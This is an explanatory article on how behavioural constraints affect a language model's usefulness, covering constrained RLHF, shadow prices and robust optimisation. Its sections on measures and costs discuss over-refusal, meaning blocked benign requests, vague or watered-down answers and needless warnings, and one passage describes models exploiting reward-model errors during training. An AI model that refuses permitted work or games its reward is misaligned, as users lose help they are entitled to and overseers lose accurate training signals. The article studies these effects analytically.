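# How adding behavioural constraints affects a language model's usefulness

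## What is a behavioural constraint, and how is usefulness measured?

A large language model is a computer program that answers requests in text and, increasingly, carries out whole tasks such as writing software. A behavioural constraint is a requirement on how the model behaves, beyond doing the task well. For example, a bank may want its assistant to discuss only banking, and a company that builds models may want them never to help anyone build a weapon. A model in ordinary use works under many constraints at once, and each may make it less useful. How much less depends on the constraints and on what counts as usefulness.

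### Training from human preferences

A model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then give it examples of good answers to imitate, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In the next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one.

A reward model is a second model that learns from these choices to score any response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formula. The chance that people prefer response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a one-point lead about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the choices people made. The language model then writes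 many responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Left to itself, this last step can go wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes how a model can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that score well only because they exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that training maximises

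average reward − β × drift.

Drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which captures how differently two models spread their probability over possible responses. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point and the less it can change to increase its reward. In *Lecture 10* of a course on these training methods, Lambert points out that several 2026 recipes for models that use tools, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop the penalty. Such training relies more on rewards that a program can verify, which are harder to exploit than a reward model's scores.

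### Four forms of constraint

The simplest constraint is a prompt rule, an instruction in the text that the model receives along with the request. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, gives the example of a business that tells the model to respond only in formal English. Whoever writes the prompt can add or delete such a rule in seconds.

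A written training principle is applied earlier, while the model is being trained. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, the model uses these principles to critique and revise its own responses, as Fortune (2026) reported. One of Anthropic's principles is an absolute ban on meaningful help with bioweapons attacks. Under most of the others, the model is meant to weigh considerations against each other, because Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to strict rules.

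Developers can also turn a requirement into a number. A cost signal scores how far a response breaks one requirement, and a threshold limits the cost. To build one for harmfulness, Chittepu and colleagues train a cost model in much the same way as a reward model, except that it learns from comparisons in which people mark the more harmful of two responses. Training then has to solve this problem:

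maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ τ,

where τ is the threshold. An average can hide a good deal. Suppose that nine responses have a cost of −1 each and a tenth has a cost of 5. The average is −0.4, which meets a threshold of zero, although one response in ten is well over the line. A threshold can instead cap the chance of a violation. A cap of 5% on responses with a cost above zero would reject the same ten responses.

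The remaining form of constraint is a filter outside the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for requests and outputs in risky areas of biology. Claude Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities, answers in place of Claude Fable 5 when a classifier flags a request. Fable 5 itself is unchanged, but because the answer comes from Opus 5, measuring what Fable 5 can do reveals little about the answer that user received.

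An experimenter can isolate the effect of a prompt rule or a filter by removing it and running the same model again. Training in a constraint changes the model itself, so a fair test needs a second model that differs only in that constraint. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, built such a pair at OpenAI. They kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the training data the same. One model learned when to refuse, and the other learned to give the most helpful answer that the safety policy allowed.

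### Measures of usefulness

A natural first measure of usefulness is task success, the share of tasks that a model gets right, such as writing code that passes its tests or doing a sum correctly. A fall in task success under added rules can be hard to interpret, because the model may have been unable to do some of the tasks even without the rules, or the rules may have made some of them impossible.

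Task retention deals with that problem by counting only tasks that the model has already solved. It is the share of those tasks that the model still solves once the rules are in place. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, call their version SustainScore. They derive the rules from the model's own successful answer, so the model has already shown that it can solve the task and meet the rules together. If that answer had four paragraphs, for example, a rule may ask for four paragraphs. Even so, the rules need not account for every lost task, because changing the prompt can itself cause some failures. When the researchers reworded mathematics problems at greater length without adding rules, six models still solved between 92.6% and 97.9% of the problems they had solved before.

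Compliance measures how well a model follows the rules, and it can be counted in two ways. Per-rule compliance is the average share of rules that a response satisfies. Joint compliance is the share of responses that satisfy every rule. The two can differ widely. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reports a model that, when given eight rules, passed about 41% of individual rules but passed all eight only 5.7% of the time. Joint compliance matters more to a customer who needs every field of a form to be valid.

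Over-refusal means declining or blocking a harmless request, or needlessly weakening the answer. Outright refusals are the easiest kind to count. Askell and colleagues also object to vague answers given out of caution, unnecessary warnings, and help that is watered down without the user's knowledge. A test that searches for refusal phrases will miss most of these.

This invented example applies all these measures to one model. A developer gives the model 100 coding tasks, first without rules and then with eight rules per task. The developer also sends it 100 harmless requests that look a little like harmful ones.

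| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task success without rules | 80 of 100 tasks | 80% |
| Task success with eight rules | 60 of 100 tasks | 60% |
| Task retention | 56 of the 80 tasks solved without rules | 70% |
| Per-rule compliance | 760 of 800 rule checks | 95% |
| Joint compliance | 66 of 100 responses | 66% |
| Over-refusal | 3 of 100 harmless requests | 3% |

With the rules added, the model fails on 24 tasks it used to solve and solves four it used to fail, so its task success is 60% rather than 56%. A third of its responses break at least one rule. A programmer who relied on the model would notice the lost tasks and broken rules, but an advertisement could leave them out and truthfully report 95% compliance and 3% over-refusal. The table doesn't give the share of responses that solve the task and obey all eight rules, which is probably the figure the programmer wants most.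 From these counts, it could be anything from 26% to 60%.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how the testing company Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Filters blocked many of the questions before they reached the model. The score was 93.18% when a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 at the time, answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted each block as a failure. On the company's overall index, the same change in counting lowered the result only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because the loss was concentrated in a few subjects.

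Helpfulness scores also depend on which responses are counted. Yuan and colleagues grade helpfulness from 1, for a response of no value such as a flat refusal, to 4, for a full answer. They grade only the responses they have already judged safe. This stops a dangerous answer from earning credit for being thorough, but two models' averages may then cover different sets of responses, which makes the scores hard to interpret without the safety rates. Anthropic reports both how often Claude Opus 5 responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses benign ones. The second rate matters because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first.

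### Three ways a constraint can cost something

A constraint may forbid a useful answer. Anthropic's biology filter still diverts professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, since the same knowledge could help an attacker. Anthropic accepts that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The OpenAI policy that Yuan and colleagues describe allows a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but not the details, which a crime novelist might well want. In such cases the constraint is working as intended, so the model can give the useful answer only if someone loosens it. The helpfulness gained per unit of loosening is known in optimisation theory as a shadow price.

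Harmless requests can also trigger a constraint. At launch, Fable 5's filter blocked people who wanted help with lab results or school biology, though their requests raised no concern about weapons. Prompt rules and training principles also misfire. Askell and colleagues imagine a model that learns to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person. In such cases, a more accurate constraint could restore the lost usefulness without reducing protection.

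Developers sometimes block harmless requests on purpose, so a forbidden answer can be hard to distinguish from a misfire. Anthropic's biology filter has a safety margin, a band of requests that are very likely benign but that the filter stops anyway. In its August 2026 account of the filter, Anthropic counts low-risk requests inside the margin as false positives. For the later Fable 5.1, it defines a false positive as a use that "the classifier is not intended to block", which seems to exclude requests in the margin. The same blocked question could therefore raise the false-positive rate under one definition but not the other. A workable test is whether the people who wrote the constraint would still want the request blocked if they knew everything about it. If they would not, the block is a misfire, even if they created the margin deliberately.

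Finally, a constraint may burden the model so that it does the task worse, even when the constraint rules out nothing useful and is not misapplied. Qi and colleagues added five rules to each coding task, all drawn from the model's own earlier solution. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model that scored 90.9% on a standard test of instruction following, then solved only 50.8% of the tasks it had solved before. The burden can also reduce compliance instead of correctness. In *SciIF* (2026), a benchmark that attaches rules to scientific problems, compliance fell steeply for nearly all models as the number of rules increased, while the correctness of their answers stayed comparatively stable. Reducing this burden takes a more capable model, or a way of enforcing the rules that does not add to the model's work during the task, rather than a looser safety policy.

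### Number and strictness

How tight a constraint is differs from how many constraints a model has, though people often say a model has too many when they mean that one is too tight. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules of its biology filter to exempt benign uses in detail and retrained it. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests that went to the weaker model fell by about 85%, although the number of filters hadn't changed. Chittepu and colleagues also adjust the tightness of a single constraint, in their case one on harmfulness measured by a cost signal. They tighten it during training by requiring that the average cost, plus a margin for statistical uncertainty, stay below the threshold. A single prompt rule can also greatly reduce accuracy. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an experiment in which a requirement about the form of the answer cut one model's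 accuracy on school-level arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%.

Overlap and reliability also complicate the count, since two rules may restrict the same behaviour, and a filter may be right 99% of the time or 80%. *MetaAct* (2026), a study of agents whose actions pass through executable rules, found that the rules blocked about 35% of actions under a task's own specification, 45% under large sets of compatible rules, and 51% when the rules overlapped in scope. Comparing the first and last figures would overstate the effect of the number of rules, because part of the difference comes from overlap. The count also depends on convention, since "Answer in formal English, in under 100 words" could be one rule or two.

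Kutomanov tries to avoid this problem by using rules that are as alike as possible. Each tells the model to replace one particular word with another in a meaningless text, so the rules are equally hard and a program can check every replacement. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, could follow about 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. At the highest density of words to replace, it could follow only 18 or 19. So even when the rules are alike, the load depends on how often they apply as well as how many there are. The test is well controlled but unrealistic, since people rarely need a model to replace words in meaningless text.

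The question is how a model's usefulness changes as the number of constraints grows, other things being equal. Here, "other things being equal" means that each added constraint is as strict and as reliable as the existing ones, applies as often, and overlaps with them no more than they overlap with each other. Changes to real systems seldom meet these conditions, and the answer may depend on how usefulness is measured. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with several rules, the pass rate for individual rules stayed flat as rules accumulated, but the share of tasks in which the model met every rule kept falling.

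## When does an added constraint lower the best achievable helpfulness?

The training problem with one cost signal extends directly to several. Let r be the reward model's score for a response, c₁ to cₘ the scores from m cost signals, and τ₁ to τₘ their thresholds. The developer wants the model that solves

maximise average r − β × drift, subject to average cᵢ ≤ τᵢ for every i from 1 to m.

We again measure drift from the starting model, which we now call the reference model. In this section, helpfulness means the whole objective, which is average reward minus the drift penalty. We treat the cost signals as exact, whereas robust optimisation uses a protection level to guard against errors in several coefficients at once.

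### Binding and slack constraints

Suppose a developer has found the most helpful model that meets four constraints and then adds a fifth. Any model that meets all five also meets the first four, so it was already available, and the new best model can't be more helpful than the old one. If no model meets all five, the optimum is by convention minus infinity, so the optimum still doesn't rise. This argument needs no assumption about the shape of the problem, so it applies to neural networks.

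The fifth constraint lowers the best achievable helpfulness if the old best model breaks it. The developer then has to choose a different model, and no other model is equally good. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) shows that the drift penalty makes the best model unique when the developer can choose any probability distribution over responses. If the old best model already meets the new constraint, it remains the best and helpfulness doesn't change. For example, a limit on swearing has no effect on a model that never swears. A constraint is called slack when the best model meets it with room to spare.

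### The reweighted model

One can find the best model by giving each cost cᵢ a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 and subtracting the weighted costs from the reward r. For fixed weights, this is an ordinary RLHF problem with the reward r − Σλᵢcᵢ, where the sum runs over all constraints.

Take a single request, and let π(y) be the probability that the model gives response y. Raising π(y) slightly earns r(y) − Σλᵢcᵢ(y) per unit of probability and adds β × (ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) to the drift penalty, where π_ref is the reference model. At the optimum, the difference between these two amounts must be the same for every response. Otherwise the developer could do better by moving some probability from one response to another. Rearranging gives

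π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp((r(y) − Σλᵢcᵢ(y))/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best model is thus the reference model with some responses made more likely and others less. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive this result for one constraint, and Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, derive it for any number.

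The developer must still find the right multiplier for each constraint, which is the weight that constraint gets in the training objective. A constraint's multiplier is zero unless the model's average violation score equals the threshold, a condition Boyd and Vandenberghe call complementary slackness in *Convex Optimization*. With one constraint, raising the multiplier never raises the average violation score, so a developer can find the right value by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. With several constraints, training algorithms search for the multipliers in different ways. The weighted problem gives the same answer as the original one if a single model meets every threshold with room to spare, a requirement known as Slater's condition.

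In an invented example of the formula, a reference model gives each of three responses to a request a third of the time. A detailed answer has a reward of 2 and a harm cost of 1. A cautious answer has a reward of 1, a refusal has a reward of 0, and neither has any harm cost. With β equal to 1, the best models are as follows.

| Threshold on average cost | Detailed answer | Cautious answer | Refusal | Price λ | Best objective |
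|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 37% | 13% | 0.69 | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 51% | 19% | 1.53 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 66% | 24% | 2.88 | 0.61 |

A threshold of 0.7 does not lower the best achievable helpfulness, because the best unconstrained model already has an average cost of 0.67. As the threshold tightens, refusals rise from 9% to 24%, even though a refusal is less useful than a cautious answer and no safer. Refusals rise because the formula scales up all harmless responses by the same factor.

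Suppose the developer also caps refusals at 15%. With a harm threshold of 0.7 or 0.5, the cap is slack, so it doesn't lower the objective. With a threshold of 0.3, it binds and lowers the objective by about a further 0.006. A constraint that has no effect on its own can therefore lower the objective when the developer tightens another.

### Shadow prices

Where the optimum changes smoothly with the threshold, λᵢ is the helpfulness gained per unit of loosening constraint i. In the example, loosening the threshold by 0.01 gains about 0.007 when it starts at 0.5 and about 0.029 when it starts at 0.1. The second developer would gain about four times as much, and so has more reason to reconsider the limit.

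For larger changes to the threshold, the constraint's Lagrange multiplier gives only a bound on the change in helpfulness. Boyd and Vandenberghe's sensitivity analysis implies that loosening the threshold gains at most the multiplier times the change, and tightening it loses at least that much. At a threshold of 0.5, the bound for a change of 0.2 is 0.14. Loosening to 0.7 gains 0.06, and tightening to 0.3 loses 0.22. A small multiplier therefore means that loosening the constraint would gain little, but tightening it could still reduce helpfulness substantially.

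The constraints' Lagrange multipliers aren't always unique. If a developer enters the same constraint twice, its multiplier of 0.69 can be split between the two copies in any proportion, so no calculation can determine which copy caused the loss. Huang and colleagues prove that the multipliers are unique when the constrained scores are linearly independent, meaning that no weighted combination of them depends on the request alone. In Latham and Moharrami's setting, every score is a weighted sum of the same d features of a response, so more than d constraints can't all be independent and the guarantee of uniqueness no longer applies.

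Latham and Moharrami also limit how high the prices can go. Suppose that one model meets every constraint, with room ρᵢ to spare on constraint i. Then

Σρᵢλᵢ ≤ unconstrained optimum − helpfulness of that model.

In the example with a threshold of 0.1, the best completely harmless model has an objective of 0.21 and 0.1 of room to spare. Tightening the threshold slightly can therefore lower the best achievable objective at a rate of at most (1.31 − 0.21)/0.1, or 11, per unit of threshold. The true rate is 2.88, so the bound is loose, but it correctly shows that a small tightening may greatly lower the objective when even the safest model has little room to spare.

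### Why further tightening costs more

In the table, three equal steps of 0.2 reduce the objective by 0.06, 0.22 and 0.42. In general, each equal step reduces it by at least as much as the one before; that is, the optimum is concave in the thresholds.

The proof mixes the best model for a threshold of 0.5 with the best for 0.1, answering each request with one or the other with equal probability. The mixture's average cost is at most 0.3, and its average reward is halfway between those of the two models. Its drift is at most halfway, because a mixture's KL divergence never exceeds the average of its components' divergences. The best model for 0.3 must be at least as good as this mixture, so its objective is at least halfway between those of the other two. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) uses the mixing argument, without a drift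 penalty, for agents that take a series of actions.

Concavity applies when a developer tightens existing constraints. It doesn't imply that adding a tenth constraint lowers the best achievable helpfulness more than adding a ninth, since a tenth that duplicates the ninth doesn't lower it at all.

The proof also depends on being able to choose any probability distribution over responses. A developer can choose only a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't generally give a network that answers like each of them half the time, and there may be no setting of the weights that does. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives guarantees for a method of training under a cost limit, but the obstacle to extending its theory to models defined by their parameters is that the problem may no longer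 be convex. A developer could restore the guarantee by keeping both networks and choosing between them at random for each request, but would then have to run two models.

How much this matters depends on how flexible the network is. Paternain and colleagues consider networks that can imitate any behaviour to within an error ε. With these networks, the value a developer finds by using shadow prices falls short of the ideal by at most an amount proportional to ε. The constant of proportionality includes the sum of the shadow prices, so the guarantee is weaker when many constraints have high shadow prices.

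A simulated agent illustrates this. It has to reach a goal by one of two bridges while avoiding the unsafe one with 99% probability. The shortfall grew when the agent had to treat larger groups of squares alike, and when the groups were very large, it couldn't learn a successful route at all. A large language model is far more flexible than this agent, but the result doesn't provide a value for its ε. It is therefore reasonable to expect the marginal loss of helpfulness to rise in a trained network, but this isn't proven, although it remains true that an added constraint can't raise the optimum.

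### The same number of rules can cost very different amounts

Suppose a model has five rules, each of which excludes 4% of the useful answers it would otherwise give. The share that remains depends on how much the exclusions overlap. If all five rules exclude the same answers, 96% remain. If no answer breaks more than one rule, 80% remain. If the exclusions are independent, the share is 0.96⁵, or about 81.5%.

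When rules forbid some answers outright, the best model that obeys them is the old model with the forbidden answers removed and the other probabilities scaled up in proportion. If a share s of the old model's answers to a request is still allowed, the objective for that request falls by β × ln(1/s).

| Exclusions | Left after 5 rules | Loss from 5 rules | Left after 20 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 96% | 0.04β | 96% |
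| Independent | 81.5% | 0.20β | 44.2% |
| Disjoint | 80% | 0.22β | 20% |

Whether the exclusions are independent or disjoint makes little difference with five rules but a large difference with 20, and 25 disjoint rules would leave nothing. Independent rules lower the objective by exactly the sum of their separate losses, so five lower it five times as much as one. Disjoint rules lower it by more than that sum, because each removes 4 points from a shrinking remainder. Identical rules together lower it only as much as one.

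The share of answers a rule excludes can be a poor guide to the reward lost. A rule may exclude half of a model's answers and barely reduce reward if the other half are just as good. For the same reason, two rules that each have little effect alone can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose that half of a model's answers include a link, half do not, and users like both kinds equally. One rule allows at most 40% of answers to include a link. To obey it, the model removes links from a tenth of its answers, which leaves reward unchanged and adds a drift penalty of only 0.02β. A second rule allows at most 40% of answers to lack a link, and its effect alone is equally small. No model can obey both, because every answer either has a link or lacks one, and the two limits add up to only 80%.

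Testing each rule separately would not reveal that they conflict. Tightening both thresholds gradually would give little warning, because a model can meet both rules at 50% each with no loss of helpfulness, but no model can meet both at 49% each. The developer has to check whether a single model can meet all the thresholds together, which is why Slater's condition refers to one model rather than a different model for each constraint.

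### How many constraints can matter at once

In some problems, most constraints have no effect on the optimum, however many there are. If the allowed points form a polygon and helpfulness rises steadily in one direction, the best point is a corner, where two edges meet. Removing all the other edges leaves the optimum where it is. With d variables, at most d constraints are needed to fix the optimum. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), an overview of optimisation under uncertainty, gives a related result for convex problems: at most d of the constraints would change the solution if removed individually.

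In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) fitted the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language model responses, describing the responses by 15 features. They then calculated which behaviour would maximise average welfare if no person's welfare could fall below a given floor. Each person adds a constraint, but with 15 features, at most 15 of the 2,387 constraints are needed to fix the optimum. They found that the loss in average welfare came from a few people whose floors were binding, and that it grew as the floor rose. They assumed that each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the features, and they didn't train a language model under the constraints.

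The bound is of little use for a real network. If the variables are the network's weights, d is in the billions, far more than the number of rules anyone would write. If the variables are the probabilities of all possible responses, the problem is convex, but d is even larger. In either case, the bound doesn't rule out that every one of 50 or 500 constraints matters.

The bound may not hold for the weights, because that problem isn't convex. Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, point out that in general any number of the constraints in a non-convex problem, up to all of them, can determine the solution. These can include slack constraints, which the solution satisfies with room to spare. Suppose helpfulness is a landscape with two hills, and a constraint rules out the higher one. The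 developer then ends up at the top of the lower hill, where the constraint may be slack. If it is, its shadow price there is zero, because loosening it slightly changes nothing, but removing it would make the higher hill available again. For a trained network, therefore, a shadow price of zero doesn't prove that a constraint has no effect on the best achievable helpfulness.

### When a constraint improves a trained model

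Developers sometimes add a restriction because they expect it to improve the model, which seems to contradict the rule that constraints can't help. For example, they use the drift penalty partly to keep the model's language from deteriorating. The penalty has the same effect as a limit on drift, with β as the limit's Lagrange multiplier.

The contradiction is only apparent, because the rule concerns the highest achievable score on a fixed objective, and the reward in that objective is only a proxy for what people want. In the three-response example, suppose that the reward model scores detailed answers at 2 when they are worth only 0.5 to users. Adding a harm threshold of 0.1 then raises the true average value of the responses from 0.58 to 0.71, while the objective that the developer maximises falls from 1.31 to 0.61. The constraint helps users because it happens to suppress the answers that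 the reward model overrates.

Huang and colleagues cite earlier research for the claim that optimising an inaccurate reward alone often worsens true performance, but they don't measure how much of that loss a constraint can recover.

Training may also stop short of the optimum. Paternain and colleagues show that when each training step is only approximate, their method ends up near the best solution rather than at it. An added constraint might steer training to a better or worse point in that region. The reward model's score would reflect a gain of this kind, but detecting a gain from correcting a bad reward may require human ratings or task results.

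## What does robust optimization say about the price of protection?

So far the numbers in each constraint have been exact, but in practice people measure or estimate them, and a solution that only just meets a constraint on paper may break it in reality. Robust optimisation looks for solutions that still meet every constraint when the data are somewhat wrong. The price of robustness is the objective value that a planner gives up for this safety. Bertsimas and Sim introduced the term in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) defines it as the performance that a robust solution loses if the data turn out exactly as expected, so the planner gives it up even if no error occurs.

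Most of the theory below concerns linear problems, in which each constraint has the form

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b.

The x's are decisions, such as how much of each product a factory makes. The a's are coefficients, such as how much raw material one unit of each product uses, and b is a limit, such as how much material is in stock. The coefficients are uncertain.

### Why small errors matter

*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) examines one constraint from PILOT4, a linear problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints in NETLIB, a standard collection of test problems. The constraint has coefficients such as 15.79081 and 84.644257. Such numbers usually describe machines or forecasts, and the book argues that they are unlikely to be accurate beyond three or four digits. If each may be wrong by 0.1%, the usual optimal solution can miss the constraint by 450%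 of the required amount. In 1,000 simulations with random errors, the solution broke the constraint half the time, and the average violation was 125%.

This happens because large terms almost cancel. At the optimal solution, the positive terms and the negative terms each add up to about 105,000, and the difference between the totals is the required 23.4. A 0.1% error in the negative terms is about 105, or four and a half times the required amount.

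Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, studied 90 NETLIB problems. In 13 of them, errors of only 0.01% in the data caused the usual solution to violate some constraints by more than 50%. A robust solution that protected against errors of 0.1% had an objective value less than 1% worse than the usual solution's in every problem.

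In *Robust Convex Optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) designed a truss, a structure of thin bars, to be as stiff as possible under one main load. A force a tenth as large, applied elsewhere, made the truss give more than 3,000 times as much as it did under the main load. A robust design gave only 0.24% more than the original under the main load and was about equally stiff under every small load. Many real problems have a large set of nearly optimal solutions. Ordinary optimisation tends to pick one at the edge of the set, where a small error can be disastrous, while a robust method picks one further inside.

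### Protecting against the worst case

Suppose that coefficient aⱼ may be wrong by up to dⱼ in either direction. An error of that size uses up dⱼ|xⱼ| of the limit. The simplest protection is to leave enough room for all the errors at once:

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + (d₁|x₁| + … + dₙ|xₙ|) ≤ b.

In *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming* (1973), Soyster let each decision's whole column of coefficients vary within a set and required the constraints to hold for every combination of columns. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, explain that this amounts to setting every coefficient to its worst value. The problem stays linear and easy to solve, but they call the approach extremely conservative because coefficients are rarely all at their worst together.

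In an invented example, a constraint has four uncertain coefficients, whose errors could use up 8, 5, 3 and 2 units of the limit. Soyster's method keeps all 18 units free.

### Ellipsoids

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's alternative starts from the engineer's rule of thumb that a random quantity almost never exceeds its average by more than three standard deviations. Instead of the sum of the possible errors, they reserve

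Ω × √((d₁x₁)² + … + (dₙxₙ)²),

where Ω is a safety factor. This is the room needed to withstand every combination of errors inside an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere centred on the expected values. If the errors are independent, average zero and stay within their bounds, the chance of breaking the constraint is at most e^(−Ω²/2). An Ω of 5.26 brings this below one in a million, however many coefficients are uncertain.

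The ellipsoid's advantage over Soyster's method grows with the number of coefficients. If 10,000 errors could each use up one unit, Soyster's method reserves 10,000 units and an ellipsoid with an Ω of 5.26 reserves 526. With only a few coefficients, the ellipsoid can reserve more than the errors could ever use. In the four-coefficient example, limiting the chance of violation to 1% requires an Ω of 3.03 and a reserve of 30.7 units, although the errors can use at most 18. Ben-Tal and colleagues solve this by protecting only against errors that lie both inside the ellipsoid and within their individual bounds.

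The remaining drawback is that the square root makes the problem nonlinear. Computers can still solve it efficiently, but it takes more computation than a linear problem.

### The protection level

Bertsimas and Sim found a way to avoid planning for every coefficient's worst value at once while keeping the problem linear. For each constraint i, the planner chooses a protection level Γᵢ between zero and the number of uncertain coefficients in that constraint. The solution must stay feasible if any Γᵢ of those coefficients take their worst values and the rest stay as expected. If Γᵢ is 2.5, two coefficients may take their worst values and a third may move halfway to its worst value.

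The necessary reserve, called the protection function βᵢ(x, Γᵢ), is the sum of the Γᵢ largest possible errors dᵢⱼ|xⱼ|. If Γᵢ is not a whole number, its fractional part is multiplied by the next largest error and added to the sum. In the four-coefficient example, the reserve is 8 when Γ is 1, 13 when Γ is 2, 14.5 when Γ is 2.5 and 18 when Γ is 4. Setting Γ to zero means ignoring the errors, and setting it to its maximum gives Soyster's method.

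One difficulty is that the largest errors depend on x, which the computer has yet to choose. Each constraint therefore contains a small maximisation problem of its own. Imagine an opponent who assigns each coefficient a share uⱼ of its maximum error, from 0 to 1, and wants to do as much damage as possible with shares that add up to at most Γ:

maximise Σ dⱼ|xⱼ|uⱼ, subject to Σuⱼ ≤ Γ and 0 ≤ uⱼ ≤ 1.

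This is a linear problem for any given x, so it has a dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value:

minimise Γz + Σpⱼ, subject to z + pⱼ ≥ dⱼ|xⱼ|, with z and every pⱼ at least zero.

Here z is a flat amount reserved per unit of Γ, and pⱼ is a top-up for an error larger than z. With errors of 8, 5, 3 and 2 and a Γ of 2.5, the best z is 3. The flat part is then 7.5 and the top-ups are 5 and 2, for a total of 14.5, which matches the direct calculation. Any other z gives a higher total, so the reserve can be too large but never too small. The computer can therefore choose z and the top-ups together with x, which removes the inner maximisation and keeps the whole problem linear.

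The method also works for problems made up of yes-or-no choices, such as which roads to include in a route. If there are n choices and only the costs are uncertain, solving at most n + 1 ordinary versions of the problem, each with adjusted costs, gives the robust solution.

### The chance of violation

More than Γ coefficients may turn out wrong, so Bertsimas and Sim also calculate how often the constraint can fail. They assume that the errors in a constraint are independent, stay within their bounds, and are symmetric, meaning that an error of a given size is as likely to be up as down. With n uncertain coefficients, the chance of violation is then at most

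e^(−Γ²/(2n)).

In the proof of the bound, ηⱼ is each error as a share of its maximum, between −1 and 1. For a whole-number Γ, the constraint can fail only if the total error exceeds the reserve, which covers the Γ largest possible errors. Dividing by the smallest of these shows that failure requires Σγⱼηⱼ > Γ, where γⱼ is 1 for a covered coefficient and at most 1 for any other. For any positive θ, the chance of this is at most e^(−θΓ) times the average of e^(θΣγⱼηⱼ). Because the errors are independent, that average is a product of n averages, each at most e^(θ²/2) because the errors are symmetric. The chance of failure is therefore at most e^(nθ²/2 − θΓ), which is smallest when θ is Γ/n, giving the bound e^(−Γ²/(2n)).

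Ben-Tal and colleagues prove the same bound without symmetry, provided that each error averages zero. Independence is harder to do without.

The guarantee can hold even when every possible outcome has more than Γ errors. Suppose that every coefficient is always wrong by its full amount, up or down with equal probability. Then all n coefficients deviate every time, so for any Γ below n, the planner explicitly protected against none of the possible outcomes. The constraint still usually holds, because errors in the helpful direction offset harmful ones.

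Bertsimas and Sim also derive a sharper bound, roughly the chance that n tosses of a fair coin give at least Γ more heads than tails. The two bounds require the following protection levels to keep the chance of violation to 1%.

| Uncertain coefficients | Γ by the simple bound | Γ by the sharper bound | Share of coefficients, sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 82% |
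| 100 | 30.3 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 105 | 5% |

With five coefficients, only full protection guarantees that the constraint fails no more than 1% of the time. All five coins come up heads 3.1% of the time, so any gap in the protection could push the failure rate above 1%. With 200 coefficients, a Γ of 33.9 is enough. This result depends on which bound is used, since the simple formula guarantees only that the chance of violation is below 5.7% for the same Γ.

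The required Γ grows roughly with the square root of n, the number of uncertain coefficients, because independent errors partly cancel. If each error is plus or minus one unit, the worst total for n errors is n, but the standard deviation of the total is √n. A fixed chance of violation corresponds to a fixed number of standard deviations, about 2.3 for 1%. Quadrupling the number of uncertain coefficients therefore roughly doubles the required Γ and halves the share of coefficients to protect.

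### What protection costs

Bertsimas and Sim test the method on a knapsack problem, in which a planner chooses from 200 items of uncertain weight to get the most value within a weight limit. Without protection, the highest value is 5,592. Full protection lowers it by 5.5%. Setting Γ to about 37 lowers it by only 1.54% and keeps the chance of exceeding the weight limit to at most 0.57%.

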